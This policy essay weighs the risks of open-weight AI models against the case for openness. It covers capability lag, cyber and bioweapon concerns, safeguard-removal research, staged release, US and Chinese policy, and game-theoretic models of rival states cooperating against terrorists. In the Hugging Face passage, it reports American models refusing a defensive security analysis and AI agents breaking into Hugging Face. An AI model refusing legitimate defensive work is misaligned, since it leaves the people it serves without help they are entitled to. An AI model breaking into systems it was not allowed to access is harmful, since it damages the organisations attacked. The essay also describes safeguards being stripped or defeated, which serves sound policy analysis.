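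Some control is still possible after a model is published, because the firms that rent out chips or host open models could check what their customers do. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can also still work, but only at the right chokepoints. These controls will probably weaken with time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

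### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag in months by finding the closed model that an open one roughly equals and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

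| Who measured | What | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber ability, open models of January to September 2025 | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
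| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step mock company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than a model that was seven months older and not the leader at the time, so its lag on long attacks is longer than seven months. UK AISI has few such networks and treats these results as the weaker evidence.

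The last two rows may show the gap widening again, but they are also consistent with no change since the summer, because Epoch AI and UK AISI ran different tests on different models.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for. The gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the lag would be seven or eight months. The post also notes that outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

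Relying on an average lag also means assuming that open models will keep matching what closed models do. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence came from a joint British and American test, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model, open or closed, to do so, less than four months before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

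In the same test, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading US models, completing 17 of the 32 steps on average compared with their 28.5. It also failed to turn any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

Open models partly make up for being less capable by being cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt to break into a mock network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker can make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help little against a network that only the better model can break into, but they help a lot against thousands of badly defended networks.

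### What defenders can do in the meantime

During the lag, defenders can use a closed model to repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent that nobody monitors. A lag of four to seven months is enough for a bank with a good security team, but not for a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment.

Defenders also need access to the closed model, and many don't have it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. A Chinese bank may therefore get this kind of help no sooner than criminals do, unless a Chinese developer gives it early access to a similar model.

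The head start hardly matters for attacks built from published security fixes. Firefox's developers publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. Finding flaws sooner doesn't solve this, because the fix reveals the flaw. The developers would have to get updates to users faster or publish the fix later.

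Governments can stockpile treatments and require DNA suppliers to check orders, but unlike software updates, such programmes usually take years. Open models have already overtaken the chatbots used in the large laboratory trial of 2025, at least in general ability. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 152 on Epoch AI's index. Of the trial's main models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 147 and Claude Opus 4 scored 143. The index doesn't measure biology, and the trial found no clear benefit to novices. But any help those chatbots could give is probably now permanently available from open models, whose safeguards users can remove. If a closed model is ever found to give novices a lot of help, governments may have well under a year before an open model can do the same.

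### Can developers make open weights safer?

One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch. These models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, totalling 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as long as protections added after training.

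This is the best published result for any such method, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They also had only 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without spoiling a general-purpose model, but leaving out programming knowledge would make it much less useful. A government checking whether a foreign company had filtered its data would need to see the data or test the finished model very thoroughly.

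Another approach is to train a model so that later changes do not restore what the developer suppressed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of rounds of training meant to remove them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined protections of this kind and found that small changes to the test could defeat them. A developer can show that its model withstood the attacks the developer tried, but people who download the model have unlimited time to try others.

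Because nobody can recall the weights, a developer should be much surer that an open model is safe. Suppose that a closed developer which overlooks a dangerous ability notices after two months and withdraws the model, while an overlooked ability in an open model stays useful to attackers for 24 months, until defences catch up. If the harm per month is the same, the open mistake does twelve times as much damage. The open developer would need to make such mistakes one-twelfth as often to cause the same expected harm. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore what the public loses while it waits for a model that turns out to be safe.)

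Staged release can bring developers closer to that standard. The developer first offers the model on its own machines, where it can monitor and correct the model, and publishes the weights only after testing. Two Chinese companies did something like this in the summer of 2026, with modest results.

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint British and American test, published on 23 July, found that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber work. Moonshot still published the weights. The eleven days between the launch and the planned release of the weights would have left little time for major repairs, and the testers had no power to delay a Chinese company.

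Z.ai went further and held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the cybersecurity risk from a model so good at finding security flaws, but suggests the alarm may exceed the threat, given how far Kimi K3 was behind the leaders. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, and the Firefox result came two weeks later. The delay gave defenders some time, but the safety work did not remove the cyber abilities of the model Epoch AI tested.

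UK AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety but that combining several could reduce the risk. This seems right for biology, where filtering, testing and delay could reinforce one another. For cyberattacks, no one has published a method for releasing a very capable programming model that is useless to criminals, and there may never be one.

### The case for openness

Open weights are dangerous partly because no one can withdraw them once they have been downloaded, but this also makes them valuable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and abruptly switched off both models worldwide. A company in Brazil or Germany that had built its business on them would have lost access through no fault of its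 own. No government or developer could have taken away an open model running on the company's own machines.

Some safety research also depends on open weights. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally or whether its safeguards survive tampering. UK AISI warns about open models but also uses them for this research. A company could give researchers supervised access to closed weights, but it would then choose who could check its claims.

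Defenders of openness also fear the power of a few companies. Global Times' *What China's open-source AI reveals as a credible global shield* compares a world run by closed platforms to "digital feudalism". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and is arguing for a Chinese export, but many Americans agree. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the companies that publicly supported open-weight models on 24 July 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, an online outlet of China's state broadcaster. Several of these companies sell chips or cloud services that become more valuable when models are free, so they have a commercial interest in the debate, as Anthropic does when it warns about open models. Around the same date, nearly 200 founders of American start-ups warned their government that a ban on Chinese open models would hurt them.

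The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest single example. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack records with leading American models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, according to Yuyuan Tantian, finished the analysis within hours. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

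Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. In *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case also supports a less drastic remedy than open weights. If a closed developer had approved the security team in advance and relaxed the safeguards for it, the team would have had a better model than GLM-5.2. Such schemes exist, but they favour large organisations that a developer already knows, and the breach was under way before anyone could have applied.

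*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics bear the burden of showing marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This is a fair demand. Critics often ignored it in the early debate, pointing to dangerous answers that could also be found in a library. The laboratory trial of 2025 suggests that the added risk from that year's models was modest.

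But the demand has a weakness when each new model is compared with the previous open one, because small increases in risk compound. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth would together multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, though none would look alarming beside the one before. Reflection's biology test made this kind of comparison between its open model Beam and the existing Kimi K3. Reflection can fairly reply that if Kimi K3 is already on the internet, withholding an equally capable Beam protects nobody. Each company can say the same about the others' models, so restraint only works if the leading open developers, most of them Chinese, exercise it together. This is one of the better reasons for countries to cooperate, although open weights are also among the hardest subjects for them to discuss.

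### Beijing's interest in openness

Almost all the leading Chinese models are open, for reasons of national strategy. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing uses openness to make up for a shortage of computing power and to give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. The newsletter China Policy cites a February 2025 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, in which the academician Gao Wen credits openness with much of DeepSeek's popularity, since it lets developers adapt a model without paying the full cost of training one.

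MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, therefore warn against using talks on AI risk to press China to restrict its open models. They write that Beijing would see this as "a backdoor way" to hold back its competitiveness. They would prefer that technical experts from both countries work on making open models more secure. They say this problem is unsolved and that neither country has to lose if it is solved.

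Their warning is plausible, but the Chinese government isn't committed to publishing everything. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian wrote that China's support for openness does not mean every capability should spread unconditionally. It suggested opening basic capabilities, limiting access to some frontier ones, and applying access controls and safety tests to the most dangerous. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a similar system, in which frontier models would undergo a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China.

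The main technical document is China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 published on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Its preface describes a leap in automated, large-scale cyberattacks and raises the possibility that AI could improve itself beyond human control. It also names innovation as the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the previous version had already responded to the worldwide spread of open models. But the framework is guidance, and a company's willingness to delay a release will depend more on what regulators tell it privately.

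### Washington's change of emphasis

American policy has also favoured openness. A government report of July 2024 recommended no restrictions on open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they have "geostrategic value" and promised them "a supportive environment". An American negotiator who asked China to stop publishing weights would be asking it to give up a practice that Washington encourages at home.

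The alarm over Mythos did not change this. In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary scheme under which companies submit their most capable models for testing before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government had not published the scheme by mid-October, and Conner (2026) listed its coverage as one of the unclear points in *The Many Open Questions*. If the reports are right, the scheme exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

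American open models are much less capable than the leading closed ones, which makes the exemption less risky than it sounds. It would be harder to justify if an American company released an open model as capable as Mythos.

Since then, Washington has worried more about who makes the open models than about openness. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a congressional report published in November and cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The report also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and one of its key recommendations is that the United States build up its own open models. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks and thinks the bigger concern is dependence on China.

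The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials have so far avoided restrictions, which could anger industry and Beijing. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb, which uses an Alibaba model for customer service, but it would not stop a gang from downloading the same model.

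The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that takes more account of misuse. American laboratories would get the protection from competition law that they want so that they can share information about threats. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The institute admits that there is little room between a model good enough to beat the Chinese ones and one too dangerous to publish.

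None of these American proposals would keep an existing Chinese model away from criminals, and most have a commercial purpose. This gives Beijing some grounds for the suspicion that MacCarthy and Schonander describe. Beijing could more easily accept an American request that applied the same tests to Beam and Muse Glimmer, Meta's open model, as to Kimi and GLM.

China may also restrict access to some models without being asked. It has its own banks and hospitals to protect, and if Beijing keeps its most dangerous models inside the country for that reason, other countries will be safer too. They would still have to trust Beijing's judgement about which models are dangerous, and the Chinese state could still choose to supply one of those models to a proxy.

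## Why would rival states cooperate against a shared threat?

Governments that distrust each other will help keep dangerous AI from private attackers only if each expects to gain by it. They might, for two main reasons. First, threats that restrain a rival government fail to deter many terrorists, so both governments have to keep the means of attack away from them. Second, a rival's carelessness can undo the precautions a government takes at home.

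### Threats work better on states than on terrorists

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the act's benefits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues apply this idea to a state that tries to dominate its rivals with AI. They expect the rivals to spy on the project and sabotage it, at first secretly, for example by tampering with the training data, and if necessary by openly attacking its data centres. A government that foresees this has little reason to start such a project. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

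*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such threats risk military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. The case for cooperating against terrorists still holds, because it depends only on governments responding to threats more reliably than terrorists do.

Roughly, a threat works if

gain from the attack < chance of getting caught × cost of the punishment

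A government has territory, an economy and leaders who want to stay in power, so the punishment it faces can be enormous. An attacker who expects to die in his own attack has almost nothing to lose, and a hacker who leaves no trace is unlikely to be caught. If the threat of punishment can't be made strong enough to deter such attackers, states have to stop them from getting the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence to restrain superpowers' intentions, and on controls over chips, model weights and safeguards to limit what "rogue actors" can do.

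They want AI companies to protect their model weights against well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but they don't think companies can plausibly keep out the most capable states. Unusually, they worry less about a rival superpower stealing a model than about the public release of one that could help build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use such a model to make a bioweapon.

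The line between states and rogue actors is blurry. Rogue actors, as the term is used here, include small pariah states, which also have territory and leaders to threaten. Many non-state actors fear punishment too. Members of a ransomware gang want to live to spend their money, so a real prospect of prison may deter them, but they often face no such prospect if they live in a country that won't arrest them. Cooperation between rival states would help make deterrence work in these cases. The claim that deterrence fails is most convincing for apocalyptic sects and people who are willing to die.

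### The weakest link

Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for attackers turning to models from the least strict country. This is a form of the weakest-link problem, which economists have studied for decades.

They treat protection from such attacks as a public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why countries supply too few public goods. Each country would rather let the others pay, which economists call free-riding, and there is no world government to tax them or make them keep their promises.

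The temptation to free-ride depends on how countries' efforts combine. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) discusses three cases from Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Slowing climate change takes many countries, though Monaco's help isn't essential. Eradicating polio takes every country, which makes it a weakest-link problem. Anomaly adds that such problems give each country a reason to support the stability of all the others, because a failed state can spoil everyone else's effort.

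In a pure weakest-link problem, a country that does less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs, so it gains little by free-riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They expected the least free-riding when the result depended on the lowest contribution and the most when it depended on the highest, and the results strongly confirmed this.

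Aviation has long had to deal with weak links. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, describe how attackers loaded bombs into the FedEx and UPS cargo networks at an airport in Yemen with poor security. Once a parcel has entered the network at such an airport, careful screening elsewhere helps much less.

### A worked example

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models firms whose safety depends on one another's precautions. If the firms are identical, there are two stable outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks, one in which all of them invest in protection and one in which none does. An example with invented numbers shows when two states would end up in each outcome and when they would need an agreement.

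Suppose two rival states each have a 10% chance per year of leaking a dangerous model to terrorists, and a leak from either costs each of them $100 billion. If neither acts, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Each state can pay c per year for controls that cut its chance of a leak to 1%.

| Who has controls | Chance of a leak per year | Expected loss to each state, before paying for controls |
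|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 19 |
| One | 10.9% | 10.9 |
| Both | 1.99% | 1.99 |

A state whose rival does nothing saves 19 − 10.9 = 8.1 by introducing controls. If its rival already has them, it saves 10.9 − 1.99 = 8.91. Controls are worth more in the second case because a leak from the rival is less likely to cause the disaster anyway. If both states introduce controls together, each saves 17.01. Their behaviour therefore depends on c:

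| Cost of controls (c) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.1 | Each introduces controls whatever the other does |
| 8.1 to 8.91 | Each introduces controls only if the other does |
| 8.91 to 17.01 | Both gain from joint controls, but each is tempted to leave them to the other |
| Above 17.01 | Controls aren't worth the cost, even jointly |

If c is below 8.1, the states don't need an agreement. If it is between 8.1 and 8.91, they need only reassurance, which one state could give by going first. If the other didn't follow, the first state would lose at most 0.81 a year.

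If c is between 8.91 and 17.01, the states need an enforceable agreement. For example, if c = 12, each state loses 1.99 + 12 = 13.99 a year with joint controls, compared with 19 if neither has controls. But a state that quietly drops its controls while its rival keeps them loses only 10.9, which is 3.09 less than under joint controls.

Barrett, writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, explains that two countries can solve such a dilemma if each promises to comply only as long as the other does. In Barrett's example, a country that cheats gains 3.09 in the first year. Once its rival finds out and drops its own controls, the cheat is 5.01 worse off every year than it would have been under the agreement. The threat is believable because the rival would lose 22.9 a year if it alone kept paying for controls. Barrett warns that the threat becomes less believable as more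 countries join, because carrying out the punishment then does more harm to the countries that impose it.

Cooperation depends on detecting cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a related problem, in which two countries agree not to race ahead with AI but one might do so in secret. Monitoring has to catch enough cheating to make it unattractive, yet be cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. In one example, where the other country has 12 months to discover the cheating, a 32% chance of detection within that time is enough. If that country had only three months, monitoring would need to produce evidence four times as fast.

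### What a state gives up

The cost c includes physical security, the expense of monitoring, and the secrets that monitoring exposes. It also includes lost business, since a company that tests a model for another three months may lose customers to a foreign competitor. Governments may well care more about this lost competitive advantage than about the money spent on security.

Competition can also stop states from taking precautions that they would otherwise take unprompted. Suppose that the controls cost each state only 5, less than the 8.1 it saves by acting alone. Each state would then introduce them without an agreement. But if a state that has controls when its rival doesn't also loses 6 to that rival, acting alone costs 11, and neither state will do it. With joint controls each state loses 6.99, but a state that drops out while its rival keeps its controls loses only 4.9, so the states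 need an agreement that they can monitor.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

This simplified example assumes that the two states have the same risks, losses and costs, that each cares only about its own losses, and that each soon learns what the other is doing. It also assumes that a second leak in the same year does no further harm. If instead every leak caused a loss of 100, a state would save 9 whatever its rival did, and the range in which the states need only reassurance would disappear.

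It also has only two states. With a third state that has the same 10% chance of a leak, the overall chance is 27.1% with no controls, 11.8% with controls in two states and 3% with controls in all three. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore reduce the risk substantially but leave most of the remaining risk in other countries, as Zheng's reply to Chan implies.

The least realistic assumption is that attackers don't react to the controls. Nuclear thieves "will steal wherever they think they have the best chance of success", according to an article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Suppose a single group makes one attempt a year, always against the laxer state, with a 10% chance of success against a state without controls and 1% against a state with them. If only one state has controls, the group goes to the other and the expected loss stays at 10, but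 it falls to 1 if both have them.

Each state then gains nothing by acting alone but saves 9 by matching a careful rival. At any cost below 9, neither state wants to cheat on an agreement, because attackers would target the one that cheated. Attackers who can pick the country with the weakest controls therefore make one country's controls less useful but make an agreement easier to keep. Real attackers probably fall between having no choice of target and having a free choice, since a disgruntled employee can leak only what his own company has, while a gang looking for a permissive chatbot can try them all.

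A leak from either state hurts both, so a state may even gain by paying for its rival's controls. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a Cold War example. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Both sides benefited from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safeguards may be harder to share, because some also make a model more capable.

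### When the wrong country gets the blame

A non-state attack can also endanger a state that it doesn't hit, if the victim blames that state's government. If someone shuts down a city's electricity, the country's government may feel it has to respond before it knows who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, which they think can cause great powers to escalate. For example, attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, so traces of a Chinese model are poor evidence that the attacker was Chinese, let alone that Beijing ordered the attack.

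A state could be wrongly blamed for an attack if investigators mistake a gang for its intelligence agency, or if a proxy attacks without its sponsor's approval. Chan suggests that someone might also forge evidence to start a war.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk that a smaller conflict draws in great powers by multiplying the rates at which each step occurs, including the rate at which efforts to calm things down fail. The same method works for mistaken blame:

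runaway crises = attacks × share blamed on the rival × share leading to retaliation × share that nobody defuses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 serious attacks a decade. The victim state wrongly blames its rival's government for 20% of them and prepares to retaliate in a quarter of those cases, and diplomats defuse 80% of the resulting crises. The expected number of crises that diplomats fail to defuse is 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 a decade. If faster attacks leave less time to talk and diplomats defuse only 60%, that number doubles to 0.2, even though the number of attacks stays the same.

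Kempkey and colleagues think AI could shorten decision times and fill a crisis with convincing fakes. They note that no Cold War proxy conflict led to a war between the great powers. They attribute this to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely, and relied on direct communication and having hours to decide. AI might also improve crisis management, so the overall effect is uncertain.

A government that is wrongly blamed wants its rival to believe its denial, which is difficult if the government has a record of hiding things. Barrett mentions that China kept the SARS outbreak secret in the early 2000s, so other countries couldn't protect themselves, and that the disease was spreading around the world within weeks. International rules at the time didn't require China to report the outbreak. A phone line between governments would not have solved that problem, and it would help in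 an AI crisis only if each side had some reason to trust what it heard, perhaps because the other had been honest about smaller incidents.

### Would both sides really lose?

In the worked example, each state loses 100 from every leak. In reality, an attack may hurt one state far more than the other, and some officials in the less affected state may welcome it. Suppose A would lose 100 from a leak but B only 20, and controls cost 5. A introduces controls, but B refuses because they would save it less than 2.

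A could still pay B to act. Once A has controls, B's controls would save A 8.91, while B would need only about 3.2 to make adopting them worthwhile. Barrett observes that when countries differ a lot, some may have to compensate others, and that these differences can make a public good easier to supply. The US Congress seems very unlikely to pay for China's AI security, but the compensation could be technical help or a trade concession.

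States may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Suppose the controls in the original example placed a burden of 10 on A and only 2 on B. If both states adopted them, A would be better off by 7.01 and B by 15.01. A would accept if it considered only its own gain. If it counted each unit of B's gain as half a unit of loss to itself, it would value the agreement at 7.01 − 7.5, or about −0.5, and refuse.

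This is a serious objection. Bucknall and colleagues list helping a rival catch up among the risks of cooperating on safety research, along with leaking sensitive information. But relative gains don't rule out an agreement if the governments can spread the burden more evenly. A would accept the agreement above if B gave it 1 in compensation. American and Chinese negotiators could also offset a measure that burdens one side more with one that burdens the other more, for example by pairing limits on the best closed models with limits on open ones.

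If the costs are already equal, concern about relative gains makes a state less willing to introduce controls alone. A state that counts half of its rival's gains as its own loss will do so only if the controls cost less than 4.05, instead of 8.1, though it still prefers joint controls to none up to a cost of 17.01. Precautions that a less competitive state would take on its own therefore require negotiation and monitoring.

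### Governments that want someone to have the weapon

Proxies are a more awkward obstacle to cooperation than uneven losses. A government that arms a proxy wants at least one non-state actor to be dangerous, so it cannot easily promise to keep powerful AI from all of them. If it makes the promise anyway, it can secretly supply its proxy with AI and blame criminals.

One reply is that sponsors don't want their proxies to have every weapon. A government can give a militia drones and expect the deaths to happen abroad, but a contagious disease could spread to its own people. Sponsors also don't fully control their proxies, which may draw them into a war. Kempkey and colleagues' list of today's high-risk conflicts includes India and Pakistan, which now have opposing great-power patrons, and Sudan, where six outside states are involved. A sponsor that worries about such a war has some reason to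 keep the most destructive tools to itself.

The victim could also hold the sponsor responsible for whatever its proxy does. Ordinary deterrence between states would then apply to the proxy's actions, but only if investigators can prove the connection. Governments use proxies partly because that connection is hard to prove.

Two rivals could instead agree to act only against groups that neither supports. They could keep such a promise, and it would cover apocalyptic sects, most lone attackers and many gangs, but not the state-backed hackers who worry Britain's NCSC most.

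Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. China has long called the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, a terrorist organisation, but the United States removed it from one of its terrorist lists in 2020. An agreement that restricts a capability doesn't have to settle such disputes. Both governments could decide that no private person should have unsupervised use of a model that can design a pathogen, without agreeing on which groups are terrorists. Chan's proposal to share information about people who try to misuse AI is harder to separate from these disputes, because a government might report a dissident as a terrorist.

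### Which attacks fit the premise?

Whether both rival states would lose from an attack depends mostly on how far the damage spreads. The table gives rough judgements for attacks by groups that neither government supports.

| Attack | Who loses | Fit with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Nearly every country, though unequally | Strong |
| Collapse of a major financial system | The victim, its trading partners and its creditors | Fairly strong |
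| Malicious software that spreads by itself | Anyone who uses the affected systems | Moderate |
| Blackout in one country | Mostly the victim, unless it blames its rival | Weak |
| Chemical attack or bombing | Mostly the victim | Weak |
| Ransom attack on a hospital | The victim | Weak |

A pandemic is the clearest example of a shared threat because no government could count on keeping it out. Hendrycks and colleagues single out biological weapons as very hard to control because they can replicate. A country with better hospitals or an early vaccine would suffer less, but even a government that cared only about its position relative to its rivals would take a huge risk by counting on coming out ahead.

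A financial collapse is less clearly a shared threat. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other through trade and investment, so the failure of one country's banks or payment systems would probably hurt both. But a theft from a few banks would mainly hurt their owners and customers, and a rival state's banks might gain some of their business.

Rival states share the strongest interest in preventing a pandemic, but AI's contribution to that threat is the least certain. AI's contribution to hacking is much better established, but most hacks hurt only one side. An attack on the financial system would hurt both sides and draw on skills that models have already shown. But no private group has yet used AI to bring down a financial system, and the theft from three South Korean banks fell far short of that.

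## Did earlier agreements keep dangerous weapons from non-state actors?

Rival governments have cooperated before because they shared a fear of terrorists. They did best when they guarded or destroyed nuclear material that someone might have stolen, and worse when they had to get every country to pass laws or agree on who was a terrorist. Nobody can count the thefts and attacks this prevented, so most of the results below are actions governments took, such as dismantling warheads and passing laws.

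### Securing the Soviet arsenal

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). These countries had little money to look after them. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law under which the United States would pay to secure and dismantle its former enemy's weapons. The countries that took the money had to gather the weapons at fewer sites, keep an inventory and let American specialists work at military facilities. The programme also found civilian jobs for more than 22,000 weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their knowledge.

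The four countries received $8.79 billion between 1991 and 2012, or roughly $400 million a year, according to *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015) by Dvorkin, a retired Russian general. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) records 7,616 warheads deactivated by May 2013, out of about 13,300. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

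Two of the smaller entries on the scorecard are the most relevant to terrorism. The programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites, its full target, and paid for 616 train shipments that took warheads to safer storage or to destruction. The larger entries, such as missile silos, matter less here because terrorists have no use for them. Dvorkin adds that Russia scrapped only missiles near the end of their extended service lives, so it gave up little military strength in return for the money.

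The arrangement lasted as long as Russia needed the money. Some Russian officials complained that American specialists were seeing state secrets, and found this humiliating. In 2012, when Russia was richer, it declined to renew the agreement and offered an equal partnership instead. A narrower deal in 2013 kept most of the nuclear security work going, but relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that Russian officials told the Americans at a meeting in Moscow that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would accept no more help with physical security.

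After the quarrel, the two governments continued to work together to remove highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, from other countries, including Uzbekistan and Georgia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This work was probably easier to continue because neither side had to open its own bases or accept aid from the other.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

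In 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material by 2014. He invited other leaders to a summit in 2010, and three more followed by 2016. The summits produced no treaty. Governments brought pledges of their own choosing and reported at the next summit on whether they had kept them. In 2016, for example, Japan and the United States announced that they had finished removing more than 500 kilograms of weapons-usable material from Japan, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*.

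In 1992, 52 countries had weapons-usable material. By the start of 2010 there were 35, according to figures from Nunn in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that Nunn co-founded, put the number at 24 in 2016 in an article for HuffPost. Most of the fall therefore came before the first summit. But the pace roughly doubled afterwards, from about one country a year to nearly two. (Nunn's own count of nine countries in those six years gives a slightly smaller increase.)

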